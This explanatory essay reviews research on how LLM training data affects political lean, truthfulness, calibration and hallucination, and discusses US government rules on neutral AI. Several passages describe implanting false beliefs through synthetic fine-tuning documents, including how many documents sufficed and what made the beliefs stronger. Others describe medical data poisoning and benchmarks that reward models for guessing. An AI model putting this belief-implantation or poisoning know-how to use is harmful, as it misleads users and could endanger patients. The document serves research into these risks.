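For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples of English documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They left out code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where neutral meant having no evident slant.

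| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning on examples (OLMo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
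| Dolci DPO | Fine-tuning on preference data (OLMo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text is a small part of every dataset. The fine-tuning data contain a smaller share of it than the pretraining data, but their political text is the most lopsided. The real imbalance may be larger than measured, because the classifier recognised 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones in a test on news articles labelled by people. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a dataset could have equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles that are all wrong.

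The researchers then compared the training text with the models' behaviour on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They took 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries, gave the models 72 versions of each, and sampled 30 answers to every version. Another language model judged which policies the training documents supported or opposed. The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For Pythia the correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

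As Ceron and colleagues point out, these correlations don't show that the data caused the stances. Each correlation is also based on only eight issues. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. A stronger test would be to change the political mix of a corpus, retrain the model and see whether its answers change. The researchers cite studies in which further training slightly shifted models' politics.

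The study also suggests that a model can lean politically before fine-tuning. The OLMo 3 base model already took the same side as its fine-tuned versions on each issue, though base models answer less consistently. By contrast, base models started further to the right in the earlier research that Fulay and colleagues set out to explain. The two findings come from different models and tests, and there may be no general rule.

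Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the political make-up of their training data, rather than include equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text. They consider real neutrality impossible, since giving all opinions equal room could mean including defences of Nazism.

### Global warming and abortion

Whether a political imbalance in a corpus is a fault depends on the question. Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and this is settled even though the public is divided on it. Suppose 90% of a corpus's statements about the cause name human activity, and a developer adds copies of dissenting articles until the split is even. A base model that fits the text perfectly will then give the right answer a probability of 0.5, down from 0.9, and its loss on that answer will rise from $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Balancing the corpus makes the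 model less accurate and puts its probability for the right answer far below what the evidence warrants.

The auditor should therefore mark the denials as false and not count the original imbalance as a fault. Like the Sydney mistake, the denials can stay in the corpus, preferably with a label. The same rule has to apply when the facts are awkward for the left. Nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and a corpus doesn't need an equal number of statements denying this.

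Questions related to a settled one may still be open. Scientists can give only a range for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and accurate text gives that range. Whether to tax carbon is partly a question of values. An article may oppose a carbon tax because its writer thinks warming is natural, so an auditor of training data has to label each claim in a document separately.

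Whether abortion should be legal is a contested question of values. One TwinViews pair contrasts a woman's right to choose with a ban on the ground that abortion takes a human life. An auditor can check many factual claims about abortion, such as what the law is in Texas or how often a procedure leads to complications. But people who agree on these facts may still disagree about the moral status of a fetus. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much text to include from each side.

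Political balance in training data has no definite meaning until somebody specifies a target. Matching opinion in the United States, opinion worldwide and the arguments in philosophy journals would give three different mixes. Equal amounts of text for the two TwinViews statements on abortion would leave out everyone who wants it to be legal only in some circumstances. An auditor can at least check whether the developer named a target and kept to it, and whether the filters treat the sides alike. For instance, a quality filter might discard well-argued religious essays more often than well-argued secular ones.

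| | Cause of recent warming | Legality of abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Settled fact | Contested value |
| Accuracy | Count denials as errors | Check only the factual claims |
| Balance | Don't require equal shares | Compare the shares of views with a stated target |
| Process | Record who judged the question settled, and on what evidence | Record who chose the target, and how the filters affected each side |
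| Typical fault | The text presents a denial as fact | A view appears only in its opponents' words |

Some questions are neither settled fact nor purely a matter of political values. The effect of a minimum wage on employment, for example, is a factual question that economists still argue about. An auditor could have specialists with different politics independently label a sample of questions, then publish how often they disagreed. The labels would still depend on judgement, but outsiders could see where it mattered.

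Developers can also try to produce balance during fine-tuning, but this involves its own trade-off. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that if developers reward only an even tone across opposing political requests, the model learns to hedge, refuse or list both sides without really answering. If they reward only helpfulness, it argues for whatever position the user requests and its hidden bias remains. The paper's method rewards both in the same training run. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) also treats neutrality as something to approximate, and proposes eight techniques that apply to single answers, whole systems or the range of available models.

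### The US government's rules

The US government wants the language models it buys to be both accurate and neutral. President Trump's July executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't regulate the private market.

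In December 2025, the White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restates the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy. Vought, the office's director, also notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, an example of judging quality by use.

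Agencies have since applied the order in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The final clause omits the draft's ban on partisan or ideological judgements, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause is not yet a formal regulation, though the law firm Wiley expects rulemaking to follow, according to its article *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon has kept both of the order's principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that states compliance is mandatory and provides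 contract templates.

Supporters see no conflict between accuracy and neutrality, because they think ideology makes models inaccurate. The order's example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. In that case, removing the ideological instruction would make the pictures more accurate. Vought also argues that the principles will increase trust in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

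Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues the reverse. On this view, a model trained to be honest will contradict false claims about climate and vaccines that are more common on the far right, and one trained to be harmless will absorb progressive ideas about harm and fairness. A model that gave fringe claims equal weight would look more neutral but be less honest. The argument about honesty holds for settled facts such as the cause of global warming. But Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues' result as evidence of a general link between truth and the left, and their experiment does not support so broad a claim. The argument about harmlessness concerns which values developers choose, and they could choose others without making the model say anything false.

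Other critics doubt that anyone can apply the neutrality rule. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who calls the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" means different things to different people and could become a label for whatever officials dislike. According to the headline of The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots.

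Much of the disagreement depends on what neutrality means. The order defines it partly by process. It forbids developers to build in partisan judgements intentionally and lets them comply by disclosing their instructions and test results. A developer could follow that rule and still sell an accurate model whose answers on climate suit one party better. If officials instead test for answers that favour neither party, accuracy and neutrality will conflict wherever a party's supporters reject an established fact. The GSA's clause allows such tests, and the officials who interpret the results lack the independence of a statistical office.

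Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports both principles but criticises the budget office for letting vendors evaluate themselves and not requiring them to name their data sources. Hickok also points out that agencies kept expanding their use of xAI's Grok after civil society groups reported that it produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. Hickok recommends independent testing and suspending existing contracts if a model fails to meet the requirements.

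## Does a more accurate corpus make a more truthful model?

An independent test can show that a model gives false answers, but not what the developer should change in the corpus. The obvious remedy is to delete false statements. How much this helps depends on what a model learns from contradictory statements, which every large corpus contains.

A model might simply copy how often each claim appears in its training data, as in the example of Australia's capital, but it might do better for two reasons. Right answers agree with one another more often than mistakes do. And if false statements tend to appear in the same documents, a model could learn to recognise unreliable text. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with small models and artificial text.

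### Random errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on two versions of a corpus of 5,000 mathematics problems. In both versions, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. The errors in the first version were random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next wrong solution would contain an unrelated error. In the second version, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem misapplied the same rule in the same way, for example by expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

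The result is easy to mismeasure. Suppose an error can take $N$ forms, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are right. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and, since it can't tell which error is coming, gives each wrong answer $0.5/N$. With ten forms, that is 0.05 each. Earlier studies usually compare the right answer with one wrong answer. The right answer wins every such comparison, with $0.5/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 91%, of the probability that the two share. The model seems to prefer truth, but it is only copying frequencies. Krestnikov therefore counts every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced:

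$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

For the copying model, this share is $0.5/(0.5 + 10 \times 0.05) = 0.5$, and it stays at 0.5 for any $N$. A model therefore shows a preference for right answers only if its share is above 0.5.

| Parameters | Random errors, against one wrong answer | Random errors, against all wrong answers | Consistent false rule |
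|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the right answer held 59.0% of the probability against random errors. This is a real but modest preference, and comparing the right answer with a single wrong one makes it look three times as large. Small models put some probability on wrong answers that never occurred in the corpus, so their low figures don't mean that they favor errors. On a related corpus with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the right answer only 64.1%, while one with 86 million gave it 99.7%.

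Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. The correct solutions' shares were slightly below 50%, largely because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. In that case, the right answer's share was 55.6% for the largest model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

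How often an error occurs still matters, especially if the error is consistent. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the wrong solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. Random errors did less damage. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the right answer 36.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had reproduced the proportions in its training data.

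An earlier draft of the paper explained the preference by compression. A true system, it argued, takes less space to store than a collection of errors, so the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly a model will reject it. The main evidence came from corpora that mixed several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With two rules instead of one, the right answer won 79% of paired comparisons, up from 47%. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the wrong answers between two forms. Krestnikov has withdrawn this claim, along with the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that models favour consistent errors over the truth. The title still mentions compression, but the current version treats it as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

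Another experiment suggests that it matters whether a model can predict which error will appear. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. Every corpus in the table except the one with a single false rule had the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem. The corpora differed in how the wrong answer was chosen.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Right answer's share |
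|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation that the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By a single false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By the sum of two or three digits in the problem (two smaller models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The low share in the last row could mean that the models had become less certain about the arithmetic, rather than that they had learned the error. When only the right answer and the corpus's wrong answer were compared, a 474-million-parameter model still gave the right answer about 65% of the probability. The problems also weren't identical across the corpora, so some corpora may have been harder to learn from.

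Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one corpus, a program replaced the names in half of the text consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models favoured the original paragraph in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth here either. When the program chose replacements at random, the models favoured the original about 70% of the time. That figure can't be interpreted, because a model that only copied frequencies would have favoured the original in nearly all of these pairs, and nobody can list every possible random replacement in a paragraph.

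### Do false statements cluster?

A model could also use any tendency of false statements to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is probably more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows why this would teach a model to track reliability, even though nobody labels the pages. If a model detects that the claim about the moon is false, it can better predict the claim about the Earth, which lowers its loss.

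They calculate the gain for a very simple corpus in which every document states two facts. In a share $\rho$ of documents both are true, and in the rest both are random. If there are very many possible random answers, knowing which kind of document it is saves the model an average of

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when it predicts the second fact. The saving is a whole bit if half of the documents are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

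Even that small benefit was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true documents from false ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. After about 7,500 batches, a linear classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of document apart. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the right answer when a document had begun with a falsehood. This also happened when only one document in a thousand was false, but not when all of them were true. A corpus with no falsehoods might therefore leave a model worse at recognising them, though an even simpler version of the model did learn the distinction from true documents alone.

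Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B. When they put two false sentences before a statement about which language somebody speaks, the right answer became 4.55 times less probable than after two true sentences. Shifting the model's activations towards those typical of true sentences made the right answer more probable again, so the model had evidently not lost the fact. MASK uses neutral questions to measure belief, so by its definition the model might still have held a true belief while giving a false answer. The result fits the idea that Llama learned to track reliability from clustered falsehoods, but it could also reflect language models' tendency to continue any pattern in a prompt, including a run of false sentences.

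The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker than it appears. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 2,913 documents in which annotators had judged whether each event was a fact. The annotators labelled about 2.1% of the events "certain-false", and the share of such events varied between documents 1.23 times as much as it would by chance. The paper calls the documents news articles, but they are introductions to Wikipedia articles (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*). The annotators also judged only what the text said (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024, *MAVEN-FACT*), so an event in a true sentence such as "The band did not perform" would count as "certain-false". The figure of 1.23 therefore shows that events described as not happening cluster, perhaps because an article about a cancelled tour mentions several of them. It isn't evidence about false statements, which may well cluster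 on the web, but somebody would have to check them against the facts to find out.

### Truthful sources and convincing ones

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model groups similar writers into personas. If the BBC and the *New York Times* share a formal style and many beliefs, the model can treat them as one truthful persona. It can then predict that a writer of that kind will be right about a subject, even if its training data contains nothing by that writer on the subject.

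In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on equations attributed to invented sources. Each of the four arithmetic operators had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, some sources nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The researchers also added sources that used only three of the operators, then asked the trained model to complete equations with the fourth operator, attributed to those sources. If a source had used the true meanings of the first three, the model favoured the true answer for the fourth as well.

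In the other corpus, each of the original sources was truthful about some operators and not others. The model still saw the true meaning of every operator, but it no longer generalised in any clear way. For the most truthful new source, it even favoured the false answer. So the way the corpus distributed the truth among sources determined whether the model could use what it knew about one source to judge another.

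The experiment was simpler than training on real text. Every equation began with a token naming its source, while a model often has to infer who wrote a web page. Joshi and colleagues also made the true and false answers equally easy to compute, but in real text the truth may be simpler or more complicated than the corresponding falsehoods.

In the corpus with truthful and untruthful groups, the model computed both the true and the false answer, and a simple classifier could read either from its activations. If large models do the same, fine-tuning may only have to change which answer they give, but Joshi and colleagues leave that question to future work. They did test whether training on true answers makes a chatbot more truthful about unrelated subjects, by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' test of popular misconceptions.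 On other questions from the test, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on ordinary trivia brought no such gain. Some of the improvement may come from patterns in the test, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues don't know which features define a truthful persona. If the main one is style, a model will learn to treat whatever sounds authoritative as true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers have published many snapshots from pretraining. Each prompt gave examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge claims it would get wrong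 if it went by what sounds true. These were either surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

Instead of improving steadily, the models repeatedly switched between judging by what was true and by what sounded true, even after trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues saw similar swings in their other tests. In one, the model had to do arithmetic and ignore a shallow pattern in the earlier answers. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout. Larger models followed shallow patterns less often but still switched back and forth on harder tasks.

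This complicates the plan to compare corpora by training small trial models on them. If a developer tests one snapshot from each corpus, the difference in truthfulness may depend mostly on when pretraining stopped. Testing many snapshots would help. The choice of text may also matter. In a small experiment, Wen and colleagues continued training OLMo 3 on text selected for its effect on the arithmetic test, and could make the model settle into either doing the sums or following the pattern. They didn't try this with the test of surprising truths.

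### Which errors to delete and which to label

Curators usually consider how many statements in a corpus are wrong, but the experiments suggest that they should also check whether the errors agree with each other. Suppose that 55% of the statements about a drug's maximum dose in one corpus are wrong, and all give the same figure. In a second corpus, 60% are wrong, but they are spread evenly over twelve figures, with 5% each, so the correct figure is still the most common at 40%. A model that copies frequencies and always gives its most likely answer will be wrong every time after training on the first corpus and right every time after training on the second. This doesn't require any preference for truth. The benefit disappears if the model samples its answers, because it will then be wrong 55% of the time with the first corpus and 60% with the second.

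Krestnikov's results largely match this example. When generating their most likely solutions, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems, while those trained on consistent errors solved 35.5%.

Repeated errors are also harder to filter. Deduplication removes copies of a false article but may miss the same claim in a news report, a forum post and a textbook. Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors could evade filters that rely on diversity. Selecting for variety might even keep a version of the claim from every genre.

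These inferences come from models with at most 3 billion parameters and mostly from arithmetic, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on one false claim at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 AI-written documents that supported it, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the true figure of about 350°F. The resulting models usually applied plausible false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them when another model argued against them.

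Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, were typically enough. Making the documents more consistent with one another and more direct in stating the claim strengthened the model's belief considerably, while making them look more realistic mattered much less. With more varied documents, the model also applied the claim more widely.

Training implanted absurd claims less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A large model's other knowledge therefore gives some protection against errors that contradict that knowledge, but little against a plausible mistake about ovens. Slocum and colleagues trained a finished model on a high concentration of false text, so the number of documents needed to produce the same effect in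 pretraining could be quite different.

Developers who don't want to delete unreliable text could label its source instead. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn which labels mark reliable text. They gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions saying who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition carried one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. They then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags, but without questions that could reveal which were right. The model made more use of the definitions with the first tag.

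The effect was small, and it became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. The models also partly absorbed definitions with the unreliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain why, on one test, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable one.

Slocum and colleagues' results are less encouraging for labels. Their model's belief in a false claim did not clearly depend on whether the documents attributed it to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened that belief somewhat on some tests. The two studies' results may differ partly because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had seen many examples of one tag being wrong, whereas all of Slocum and colleagues' documents about a claim agreed. A label probably works best if the model can learn its meaning from the rest of the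 corpus, for instance from corrections of the labelled source's errors.

A label is probably enough for text that says Sydney is Australia's capital, because the corpus contains plenty of correct text and the mistake does little harm. False medical claims can do serious harm. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* adds that models often supply scientific-sounding explanations for such claims. A developer who can check only part of a corpus should therefore start with plausible medical claims that many pages repeat, and delete the false ones even if their sources have labels.

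## How does pretraining data shape calibration and invented facts?

A language model would still invent facts if its training corpus contained no false statements. For example, a base model that has read only correct birthdays may give one for a person whose birthday the corpus never mentions, and its answer will usually be wrong. Pretraining leads to invented facts for much the same reason that it leads to good calibration, and their number depends partly on how often each fact appears in the corpus.

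### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Suppose there is a set of questions on which a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, but is right only 60% of the time. The part of its loss that depends on whether the favourite is right averages

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on all these questions, its loss on them would fall to about 0.673. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so it should produce such a simple correction.

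Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its loss on them. The argument also assumes that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, which they consider plausible but prove only in weaker forms.

A model writes one token at a time, which makes some adjustments to its confidence harder than others. To lower its confidence in the answer "Paris", it has to make "Paris", "It's Paris" and every longer version less likely, starting with the first word. This requires predicting, before it writes anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris". That is easy for a question about a capital city but hard for a long calculation.

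The researchers tested this on models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. The prompts asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. In more than 650 evaluations, the base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were less accurate.

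Step-by-step reasoning made the base models underconfident, and so poorly calibrated, on the maths problems. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but many of the other answers differed from it. This fault is fairly harmless, since a user who took the most common answer would do well.

The fine-tuned models were mostly overconfident. In one comparison using Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a version also trained on preference data. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so it still penalises misplaced confidence. Preference training, including reinforcement learning, rewards whatever answers raters prefer or the reward model scores highly, which may not preserve calibration.

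The argument also applies only to questions like those in the training data, so calibration depends on representativeness. Correcting the overconfidence in the example lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. If such questions make up a millionth of the corpus, the average reduction is around 0.00000002, and training may never make the correction. Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration for a small group. Suppose that 5% of the questions a model answers with 70% confidence are in Welsh and the rest are in English. If it gets 32% of the Welsh questions and 72% of the English ones right, its overall accuracy is 70%. It looks perfectly calibrated, but Welsh speakers would be badly misled. Nakkiran and colleagues' tests of maths and general knowledge don't measure how common this is. An auditor would have to measure calibration separately for each group of users that matters.

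### Why a calibrated model invents facts

If a forecaster knows nothing about a person's birthday, the best forecast gives each date a probability of 1 in 365. A language model that assigns the same probabilities is just as well calibrated. But when it writes a sentence about the birthday, it picks one date and states it as fact, and the sentence is false 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turn this into a lower limit on how often a model invents facts. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Sums and inequalities aren't arbitrary, because they follow rules that a model can learn. In their setup, the corpus contains $n$ statements of arbitrary facts, all true and drawn at random from some source. The model then writes statements of the same kind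 without a prompt.

The derivation starts by estimating how much of the source is missing from the corpus. When one statement is removed, the remaining ones lack its fact if that fact appeared only once in the corpus. If 20% of the statements contain such facts, a fresh statement from the source has roughly a 20% chance of containing a fact that the corpus lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

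Calibration here means that the model produces statements about as often as the source does. To measure it, one groups statements that the model gives similar probabilities and compares those probabilities with the group's average frequency in the source. If 20% of what the source produces is not in the corpus, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements outside the corpus. A model that gives them less is miscalibrated by at least the difference, apart from a small correction.

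Nearly all of that probability falls on false statements. Each missing birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, and nothing in the corpus distinguishes them. So

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{facts that appear exactly once}}{n} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}.$$

The fraction is the monofact rate. One small term depends on how rare true statements are among plausible ones, and the other accounts for chance in sampling and shrinks as $n$ grows.

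If a corpus has 10,000 statements of fact, 2,000 facts appear only once, and a model trained on it has a miscalibration of 0.05, the model's hallucination rate is at least 0.20 − 0.05, or 15%, before subtracting the small terms. For a corpus this small, the sampling term is about 0.06, so the lower bound that holds with 99% probability is closer to 9%. With billions of statements, the sampling term is negligible.

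If the developer adds 5,000 statements, the effect depends on which ones. The table shows this for the same miscalibration, leaving out the small terms.

| Corpus | Statements | Facts that appear once | Monofact rate | Lowest possible hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 15% |
| Plus 5,000 new facts, once each | 15,000 | 7,000 | 47% | 42% |
| Plus 5,000 further mentions of facts already there, covering all 2,000 rare ones | 15,000 | 0 | 0% | No limit above zero |

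The 5,000 new facts are all true and make the corpus more varied. A model trained on them may answer more questions correctly, but more of what it writes unprompted will be false. This increase in false statements comes from facts that appear only once, and a corpus can cover a wide range of subjects while mentioning each fact several times. A developer who adds a collection of obituaries for variety could look for other sources that mention the same people.

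The limit also applies separately to each kind of fact, so obituaries can raise it for birthdays without changing it for capital cities. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles usually appear in many places, so the monofact rate doesn't explain why a model would invent them. Models often invented them anyway, and the paper suggests limited model capacity as one possible cause.

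Several of the assumptions are unrealistic. Each document contains at most one fact, the source never changes, and the corpus is a random sample from it. Before any adjustments, the model also has no basis for treating one unseen statement as more likely than another. Real facts often follow a pattern, as when a person eats at the same café every day, and a model that learns the pattern will invent less than the bound suggests. Assuming an error-free corpus makes the result stronger, because a model trained on a real corpus also copies its errors.

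Kalai and Vempala also show that the minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model cannot be much higher than their limit. They describe a program that memorises the corpus and usually repeats a random fact from it, but makes up a random unseen statement at a rate equal to the monofact rate. This program is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. A program that only recites the corpus would never invent anything, but it would be miscalibrated because it gives no probability to anything new. Similarly, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced its hallucinations, but its calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse.

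### Questions, and tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to chatbots that answer questions and can reply that they don't know. It compares answering a question with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by accepting the answers to which it gives a probability above some threshold. The paper proves that a model's rate of false answers is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus terms for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid to invalid answers. No judge can recognise a birthday that the corpus never mentions, so the model must also make errors when it answers.

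For arbitrary facts, this result again depends on the monofact rate, now measured by counting questions that appear exactly once with a real answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The calibration condition is also weaker than before and easier to check. An auditor with access to the model can choose one probability threshold, then compare the share of training texts that the model scores above it with the share of the model's own texts that score above it.

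The limit applies to base models, but not necessarily to fine-tuned ones. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a fine-tuned chatbot, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

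They argue that part of the reason is how developers test their models. Suppose a model knows 60 answers on a 100-question test and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. If the test gives a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise, the model scores 60 by admitting what it doesn't know and about 70 by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit for it, but may still rate it below a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

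Their remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being right expects to score

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 50%, the penalty is one point, and guessing on the 40 unknown questions would reduce the model's expected score from 60 to 40.

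The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic, but the paper doesn't test whether models would invent less if developers changed their grading. If grading does affect how much models invent, it could also affect the corpus, because developers who weight their sources by test scores might come to prefer text that makes models guess more.

### Repeating facts on purpose

The bound has miscalibration on its right-hand side, which suggests that making a model worse calibrated could, counterintuitively, reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tried this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; final version February 2026).

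The first experiments used facts from the film database IMDb and bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. After "drama", a bigram model may output the year of any drama in its data, so it easily combines true pieces into a false statement.

To control the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times and then sampled 10,000 statements from the result. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of getting more than $x$ copies is roughly

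$$x^{-\gamma} \quad \text{for } x \geq 1.$$

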